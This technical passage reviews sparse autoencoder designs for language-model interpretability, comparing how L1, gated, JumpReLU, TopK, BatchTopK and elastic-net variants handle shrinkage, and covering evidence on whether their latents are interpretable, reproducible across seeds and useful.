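Refitting corrects the strengths but keeps the lasso's choice of atoms. If two opposed features have a cosine of −0.8 and both have strength 1, the lasso sets both coefficients to 0 at λ = 0.2, and refitting leaves them at 0. Refitting can also hide a wrong choice of atoms. With atoms at 0°, 45° and 90°, the lasso code for the input (3, 1) at λ = 1 uses the atoms at 0° and 45°. Refitting raises their coefficients from 1.41 and 0.83 to 2 and 1.41, which reconstructs the input perfectly. If the input was really a sum of the features at 0°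 and 90°, the code is still wrong, but the mistake no longer shows up as reconstruction error.

The adaptive lasso (2006) gives each coefficient its own penalty weight, 1/|ẑᵢ|^γ, where ẑᵢ is a first estimate of the coefficient and γ is a positive number. Larger estimates therefore get smaller weights. With γ = 1, atoms at right angles and λ = 0.25, strengths below 0.5 become zero, a strength of 1 shrinks by 0.25, and a strength of 3 shrinks by only about 0.08. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the method can find the right atoms and reduce shrinkage, but it needs two fits, which doesn't suit an encoder that computes each code in one pass.

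A third option is a penalty that flattens out for large values. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) has slope λ at zero, like L1, but the slope falls steadily and reaches zero at aλ, where a is a setting above 1. Coefficients of that size or larger are not shrunk. MCP turns into hard thresholding as a approaches 1, and into L1 as a goes to infinity. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty keeps the slope at λ until the coefficient reaches λ, and only then reduces it.

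The table applies these rules to the five coefficients used earlier to compare ridge regression with soft and hard thresholding. The atoms are at right angles, and each rule has a cutoff of 0.5.

| Least squares | Lasso | Lasso, then refit | Adaptive lasso | MCP, a = 2 | p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.34 | −0.4 | −0.57 |
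| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A ball with inward-curving sides

The last column uses the penalty λ√|z|, the p = ½ case of λ|z|^p. Its unit ball in two dimensions is the set of points where √|z₁| + √|z₂| is at most 1. It has the same four corners as the diamond, but its sides curve inwards, so it looks like a four-pointed star. The middle of its upper-right side is at (¼, ¼) instead of (½, ½), and its area is a third of the diamond's. Its sides are tangent to the axes at the corners, so each corner narrows to an angle of zero.

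For some inputs, the nearest point of the star is a corner but the nearest point of the diamond is not. For x = (1.2, 0.8), these points are (1, 0) on the star and (0.7, 0.3) on the diamond.

The drawback appears at x = (1, 1), which is equally near two corners of the star, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and further from every other point on it. A tiny change in x can therefore move the solution from one corner to the other. The diamond is convex, so it has a single nearest point, (½, ½), which moves smoothly with x.

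MCP partly avoids this problem. With a = 2 and atoms at right angles, the squared error curves upwards more strongly than the penalty curves downwards, so their sum is still convex. With an overcomplete dictionary, the sum is no longer convex, because some changes to the code leave the reconstruction unchanged. Along those directions the error is flat and only the penalty's downward curve remains, so a solver can get stuck in a local minimum.

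Anthropic's tanh penalty of early 2024 belongs to the same family. Its slope is λ at zero but only 0.01λ at z = 3, so it barely shrinks the activations of strong features.

### Two inputs, four encoders

Most SAE remedies change the activation function, the rule that turns pre-activations into a code. Suppose an SAE has five atoms of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and its pre-activations are the inner products of the atoms with the input. One input gives (3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, −0.4), and a weaker one gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, −0.5).

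- A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty subtracts 0.5 from each value and sets negative results to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps every value above a threshold, here 0.5, at full size.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each input, here two.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values in the whole batch, here four for the two inputs together.

| Rule | Code for the first input | Code for the second input | Total squared error |
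|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | (2.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.64 |
| JumpReLU | (3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.64 |
| TopK | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.96 |
| BatchTopK | (3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.64 |

All four rules use four active latents in total. The ReLU SAE selects the same latents as JumpReLU, so its extra error comes entirely from shrinkage. TopK measures its latents correctly but distributes them poorly between the two inputs, because it drops a value of 0.6 from the first and keeps one of 0.2 from the second.

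The rules for choosing which latents are active are easy to apply but harder to train. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change which latents are active, so the choice itself provides no useful gradient. The designs differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the final version of their 2024 paper, split the encoder into two paths. For latent i, with encoder row wᵢ, the gate is

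gᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ,

and the latent is active only if gᵢ is positive. The second path computes the strength,

mᵢ = ReLU(e^{rᵢ} wᵢ·(x − b) + c′ᵢ),

and the code contains mᵢ where the gate is open and zero elsewhere. Both paths use the same encoder row, so the design adds only two numbers per latent, the scale rᵢ and the second bias c′ᵢ. With this sharing, a gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

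The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the gate values alone, so it doesn't shrink the strengths in the code. The third is the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which uses the positive gate values as strengths. Without it, only the penalty would train the gates, pushing them closed, because no gradient from the first term passes through an on–off switch. The second and third terms thus train the gates as an ordinary L1 autoencoder, whose shrunken strengths are not used in the final code. A frozen copy of the decoder computes x̂_gate, so the penalty doesn't bias the atoms.

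To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide the average squared length of the reconstructions by their average inner product with the inputs. The result, γ, is 1 for unbiased reconstructions and 0.5 if every reconstruction is half its input. A least-squares fit that misses part of its input still has a γ of 1, even though its reconstructions are shorter than the inputs on average.

They trained gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A training step for a gated SAE takes about 50% more computation, so they gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents. Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better at equal L0 at nearly every site, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents for the same quality. The clearest match is in the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where both types recovered about 97.1% of the language model's performance, on a scale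 where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. The gated SAE used 12.3 active latents per input, with γ at 1.00, and the L1 SAE used 27.8, with γ at 0.88. For attention outputs at layer 6, an L1 SAE with 15.4 active latents had a γ of 0.72. In a few Gemma runs of both types, γ was erratic, with values above 2.

Fixing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When the researchers froze a trained L1 SAE and added learned scales and shifts for the strengths, γ rose to about 1, but most of the gap between it and the gated SAE remained. They conclude that gated training also produces better encoder rows and atoms.

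A test of the atoms alone replaced each encoder with a search algorithm that built codes from the trained atoms. The gated dictionaries had only a small advantage at most sparsity levels, and the best L1 dictionary was almost as good as the best gated one. That L1 dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents, and it beat dictionaries from sparser L1 SAEs even when the search could use only ten atoms. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that training with too few active latents spoils the atoms.

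Twelve raters, all authors or colleagues with experience of SAEs, also assessed the interpretability of 342 randomly chosen latents without knowing which type of SAE each came from. They judged whether each latent had an explanation, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than L1 latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.06. The difference was 0.40 for the outputs of the neuron layers, 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. The study is good evidence that gated latents aren't much worse than L1 latents, but it is too small to establish that they are better.

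### JumpReLU and the missing gradient

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, removed the L1 term altogether. Their encoder has one path and a learned threshold θᵢ for each latent, and the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

For almost any single input, a slight change in θᵢ doesn't change the loss, so the slope is zero. But the average loss over many inputs has a slope, because raising the threshold a little switches the latent off on inputs whose pre-activation was just above it. On each of these inputs, the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error rises by however much the latent had been reducing it. The slope is that rise minus λ, multiplied by how common such inputs are.

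Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the inputs in each batch whose pre-activation lies within a narrow window around the threshold. They do this by replacing the true derivative with a made-up one during backpropagation, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The resulting gradient is approximate, and the method adds a setting, the window's width. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. They used a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to an average squared value of 1.

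The L0 term trains only the thresholds. The encoder rows and atoms learn from the reconstruction error alone, so the penalty doesn't push them to shrink strong activations. When the atoms are at right angles, the best threshold under this loss is √λ, which again gives hard thresholding.

Among SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs at every sparsity level and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. Randomly chosen latents from all three types were about equally interpretable in human ratings and automated tests. But JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents than gated SAEs that fired on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Fewer than 80 latents in a JumpReLU SAE (under 0.06%) fired this often.

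Anthropic's theory is that L1 prevents such latents by penalising strong activations. The comparison with gated SAEs fits this theory, since a gated SAE still has an L1 penalty on its gates and had fewer of these latents. The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the designs differ in other ways.

### TopK and its largest SAE

Gao and colleagues took TopK from a 2013 design called the k-sparse autoencoder. The code is TopK(W(x − b)), and the main loss is the squared error, with no penalty. Backpropagation treats the choice of latents as fixed, so only the k latents that were kept receive a gradient.

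A latent that never makes the top k is therefore dead, and without countermeasures up to 90% of latents died. To reduce this, Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder row in the direction of its atom and added a small auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their largest SAE, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead after training on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

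TopK reconstructed activations better than an L1 SAE at equal L0 and about as well as a gated SAE. Its lead over L1 grew with the number of latents. The researchers also explained latents with short patterns of tokens. At similar L0, these explanations covered over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly lower precision.

Their refinement test, which Bal later repeated on a toy network, recalculates the strengths of each input's active latents. In L1 SAEs, the strengths rose on average. In TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction, so the shrinkage was gone. Refining the L1 strengths closed only part of the gap to TopK. Two groups using different corrections thus found that an L1 SAE with corrected strengths is still worse than an SAE trained without the shrinkage bias.

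A lot of error remains even without shrinkage. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on the scale used for gated SAEs, so the 97.1% figures for Gemma-7B are less impressive than they look. A formula they fitted to the errors also implies that, with 32 active latents, about a fifth of the normalised error would remain however many latents the SAE had in total.

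### Sharing the budget across a batch

A weakness of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a rare technical term or a full stop. Gao and colleagues called this probably suboptimal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the nk largest activations across n inputs. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary term for dead latents.

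During training, an input's code depends on which other inputs are in its batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest surviving activation from each of many batches and use the result as a fixed threshold. In the two-input example, the smallest surviving activation is 0.6. Once the threshold is fixed, the SAE works as a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for all latents.

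With the same average budget, the trained BatchTopK SAEs activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. They activated very few on the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and better than JumpReLU. However, when the researchers ran Gemma on the reconstructions, JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions better except at the lowest budget, 16 active latents. They didn't test interpretability and assumed it would be similar to TopK's.

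### The adaptive elastic net

The adaptive elastic net SAE, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps the L1 term and repairs it in the way statisticians would. Its loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖².

The weight wᵢ is based on a running average of the latent's activation over the training data. It increases as this average falls relative to that of the most active latents, but stays between 0.01 and 10. The last term is the ridge penalty, which is meant to stabilise the code.

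Chaudhry and colleagues compared it with TopK on Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072.

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
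| Llama, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The elastic net usually leaves fewer latents dead than TopK, though it leaves more at the sparsest setting on Pythia. It reconstructs worse in every row of the table, and on Llama at L0 ≈ 32 it explains less than half as much variance. Chaudhry and colleagues left out TopK's auxiliary loss for dead latents to compare the methods without such aids, so the table doesn't show how the elastic net would do against TopK as Gao and colleagues trained it.

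According to one theorem, the method eliminates the shrinkage caused by L1. But on Pythia at L0 ≈ 128, the reconstructions had 88% of the original L1 norm, compared with 95% for TopK. The weights may be part of the reason. In the adaptive lasso they depend on a coefficient's strength, but here they depend on average activation, which is also low for latents that fire strongly but rarely. Rare latents therefore get a heavier penalty whenever they fire.

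Chaudhry and colleagues say that their method penalises highly active latents more, but their formula penalises them less, so it is unclear why the use of latents became more even. The ridge term is also tiny. At the value they used for Llama, λ₂ = 0.0001, their stability theorem guarantees only that the code moves at most 35 times as far as the input.

### What researchers use now

The results for gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs date from 2024. Since then, large public collections have mostly used JumpReLU. The first Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which are related networks that predict a layer's output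 from its input.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 as JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss, which trains nested dictionaries to reduce absorption. Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, also uses JumpReLU. Gemma Scope 2 comes in three sparsity levels, with targets of about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active latents. All of these are below the roughly 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the least sign of mixed features, though they studied a different model, Gemma-2-2B. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which was designed to audit the tools people use, took the sparsest level.

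The newer designs are now also easier to tune than the L1 SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains four types of SAE. It tries six penalty coefficients between 0.012 and 0.060 for L1, but sets a target of 80 or 160 active latents for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK. In 2024, Bussmann and colleagues considered the lack of such a target a major drawback of JumpReLU, because reaching a given L0 took many trial runs.

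These methods still need other extra settings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), JumpReLU needs a window of 0.001, and TopK and BatchTopK need an auxiliary loss. Researchers are also extending the older methods. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* adapts the gated design to anticorrelated features, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) divides a budget of active latents among a model's layers.

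### Zeros without an L1 ball

Gated SAEs still have an L1 penalty, so the corner argument applies to their gates as far as it applies to any SAE. It doesn't apply to JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK SAEs, because their losses have no L1 penalty.

For two coefficients of either sign, the codes with at most one nonzero coefficient are the points on the two axes. The nearest such code to x = (1.2, 0.8) is (1.2, 0), which leaves the first coefficient unshrunk. The L1 diamond is the smallest convex shape that contains the four points at distance 1 on these axes. Its corners are therefore codes with one nonzero coefficient, and requiring convexity adds its edges and interior.

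Part of the explanation for exact zeros still applies. Every input with |x₁| > |x₂| lands on the horizontal axis, so a whole region of inputs gets a zero, as in the wedges at the diamond's corners. But the output is no longer a continuous function of the input. Moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) changes the output from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). The calculations of how many active atoms L1 can recover don't apply either, because they hold only for codes with the smallest L1 norm.

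The difference between a cap and a penalty also applies to these remedies. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK corresponds to a separate multiplier, the counterpart of λ, for each input, while BatchTopK corresponds to a single multiplier for the whole batch. TopK therefore acts like a cap, keeping the number of active latents the same however large the input is. A shared threshold acts like a fixed penalty. With a threshold of 0.5, doubling the first input in the two-input example raises its fourth pre-activation from 0.3 to 0.6 and activates a fourth latent.

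Sparsity can still guide the choice of atoms without an L1 term, because limiting the number of nonzero activations also favours the directions of rare, independent features. This limit also favours absorption, so replacing the L1 penalty removes the shrinkage but not the errors caused by sparsity itself.

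## Tests of whether sparse latents are interpretable

People who call an SAE's latents interpretable may mean that each code has few nonzero entries, that a person can describe when a latent fires, or that the language model uses the property the latent detects. At most, an L1 penalty guarantees that few entries are nonzero. Whether a person can describe when a latent fires depends on the text that activates it, and whether the model uses the property depends on the model's later layers, which play no part in training an ordinary SAE.

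### The 2023 ratings

Bricken and colleagues compared the latents of their 4,096-latent SAE with the 512 neurons it was trained on. One of them rated both without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if a reader sees only their strongest activations, so they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons on how confident, specific and consistent an explanation was. A score above 8 meant the unit was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't even form a hypothesis.

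The researchers then automated the test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples, then used it to predict the unit's activations on 540 new tokens. The predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to guess which next tokens each unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

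Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar automated test on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They compared L1 latents with the stream's coordinates, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding statistically independent signals. The L1 latents did best in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The scores, which are correlations between predicted and actual activations, were modest, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five latents in layer 1. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in later layers may be best explained by their effect on the output, which the test did not measure.

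These results are good evidence that L1 latents were easier to describe than neurons, though the human ratings were made by one person on one small model. They don't show how much of the improvement the penalty caused.

### Does the model use the latents?

One latent in Bricken and colleagues' SAE fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held latents at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latents' descriptions. The SAE's training used no information about the model's outputs, so these effects are evidence that the model uses the latents. However, the researchers chose their detailed examples for ease of analysis. Across the whole layer, the SAE's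 reconstructions kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a specific behaviour in Pythia-410M. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should complete it with "Bob". They changed Bob to Vanessa, recorded the latents' activations, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. To bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence, they needed to copy fewer latents than principal components. Latents from a dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage over principal components.

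That comparison is more direct evidence for the penalty than the ratings are, because it removes the penalty and keeps the rest of the method, but it covers only one task.

### Sparse neurons can still mix features

Bricken and colleagues also tried to build language models whose own neurons activated sparsely. In the extreme case, only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still responded to unrelated things.

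Their toy model with one neuron and four mutually exclusive features, here called A to D, explains why. If the neuron fires only for A, the model's prediction is split among three tokens on three quarters of the inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the prediction is always split between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though both codes are equally sparse in the sense that at most one neuron is active.

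An SAE minimises squared error instead, which changes the comparison. Suppose the four features are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a single on–off latent helps reconstruct them. If it fires only for A, the reconstruction of A is perfect. The best single reconstruction for the other three is their average, which has a squared error of 2/3 on each, so the average error across all four is 0.5. If the latent fires for A and B, the best reconstruction in each state is the midpoint of two vectors, and the error is 0.5 on every input, so the two arrangements tie. If A's vector is twice as long as the others, the latent that fires only for A has the lower average error, 0.5 compared with 0.875 for the one that fires for A and B.

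This supports Bricken and colleagues' view that squared error avoids the problem, but only for this cause of mixing. Neither squared error nor the sparsity term measures whether latents match human concepts. Squared error still produces hedging when a dictionary is too narrow, and a sparsity term can reward absorption.

### SAEs on random networks

If descriptions of latents reveal what a model has learned, they should work much less well on a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Many latents each fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". They couldn't find sensible explanations for most of the others, and concluded that training the model had created richer structure than the text alone provides.

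The difference between trained and random networks is harder to detect in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers then tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the tokens that activated those latents. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for Pythia-6.9B, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest model. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance, so the test does detect a complete loss of information about the text.

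One possible explanation is that language is already sparse before a network processes it. If the inputs have the form Dz with a sparse code z, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code but a new dictionary, WD. An SAE can then find describable latents in a network that does no useful computation. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation in toy models. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

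Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The paper says explicitly that SAEs on trained models may well find learned features, but its results show that a high average description score is not enough to prove that they do.

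### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In some SAEs they fixed the atoms at random directions, in others they fixed the encoder rows at random directions, and in a third group they let each atom move only while its cosine with its random starting direction was at least 0.8.

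The SAEs with restricted atoms performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones. For BatchTopK, their average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. The restricted SAEs did as well or better in a test of whether changing latents can edit one fact about a city without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing current tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

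Atoms that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions could still learn a good deal. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random atom starts almost perpendicular to any particular feature, but turning it to the 0.8 limit can raise its cosine with that feature to about 0.6. Fixing the atoms completely is a stricter control, and it reduced performance more. It lowered the explained variance of JumpReLU SAEs from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score of BatchTopK SAEs from about 0.73 to about 0.60. But when a single latent was used to predict a concept, fixed random atoms scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

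The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found only three despite explaining 67% of the variance. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, TopK found 43% and the other designs found between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones.

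This test was demanding because even an exact L1 solver with the true dictionary would fail on many inputs. For a dictionary of that size, the threshold formula for non-negative basis pursuit gives a limit of about 16 active atoms. TopK's success shows that the data still contained enough information to find the atoms. The comparison did not include an L1 SAE. Heap and colleagues found that L1 SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly on easier toy data, but only for a middle range of penalty coefficients.

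### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a language model has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of such SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder rows and between the two atoms. For TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared.

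Smaller dictionaries agree much more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAEs of three sizes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with only 15 latents to sort a language model's reasoning steps into types.

| Source | Latents | Matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
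| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The models and matching rules differ, so the table gives only a rough trend. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend when they varied the number of latents on a single model.

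Latents without a match were harder to describe on average, but many had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A good description therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide the activations, but not a complete list of the model's features.

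SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of L1 SAEs on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds, though these SAEs had smaller dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary SAEs learned similar latents across seeds, while SAEs trained end to end, to preserve the language model's output, learned quite different ones from seed to seed.

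Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of SAEs on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated how often each latent reappeared across runs. Under a looser rule that compares only the atoms, the average was about 75%. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

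Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings.

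The unstable atoms also occupied similar subspaces in different runs. Two SAEs can learn the same plane but different axes within it. This makes the differences between runs less arbitrary, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to name each latent, because each name describes an axis rather than the whole plane.

### More stability from a weight penalty

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small L2 penalty on the SAE's weights to make latents more reproducible. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but average description scores hardly changed.

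They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's atom to the model's activations while it generates text. A language model judged whether the text moved towards the concept in the latent's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. Description scores also correlated more strongly with steering success, though the correlation was still only 0.14.

However, most of the latents died. One regularised SAE had 1,699 live latents, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. The steering figures also leave out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the regularised SAE because they had no valid description. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

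### Massive activations

Researchers often rank latents by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions, then study the highest-ranked ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that these can be the least reproducible latents in a TopK dictionary. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

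The cause is a few extremely large values that many language models produce in a handful of coordinates. In the middle layers of the models tested, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the activations' variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE often reconstructs this direction by combining several atoms that are tilted away from it, whose components in other directions cancel.

For example, let the dominant direction be (1, 0) and an input be (6, 0). The atom (1, 0) can reconstruct the input with a coefficient of 6. The atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it together, with a coefficient of 5 each. TopK allows either, but the L1 norm is 6 for the single atom and 10 for the pair. If a researcher removes the second tilted atom, the reconstruction becomes (3, 4), which has a large component in a direction where the input had none. This error makes the atom look important, although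 another training run might produce a different pair.

The table shows what percentage of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
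| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

This is the clearest advantage of L1 over its replacements in any of these tests. It doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding, also in GPT-2, that stable latents matter more, because the tilted atoms make up only about 1% of live latents. Across the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation.

The problem also affects reconstruction scores. SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

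A simple repair keeps TopK but subtracts each activation's component along the dominant direction before training, then adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving the tilted atoms out of the ranking worked nearly as well. On Pythia-1.4B, descriptions of the top latents also became more accurate, and the success rate for changing whether the model preferred "is" or "are" rose from 0% to over 30%.

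### Do sparsity and reconstruction predict usefulness?

Most new SAE designs became well regarded because they reconstruct activations better at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested in *SAEBench* whether better reconstruction makes SAEs more useful. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures, including description accuracy, absorption and how well a few latents can detect a concept.

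SAEs that reconstructed better did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that a short round of extra training reduced how much reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions, but raised some SAEBench scores and lowered others.

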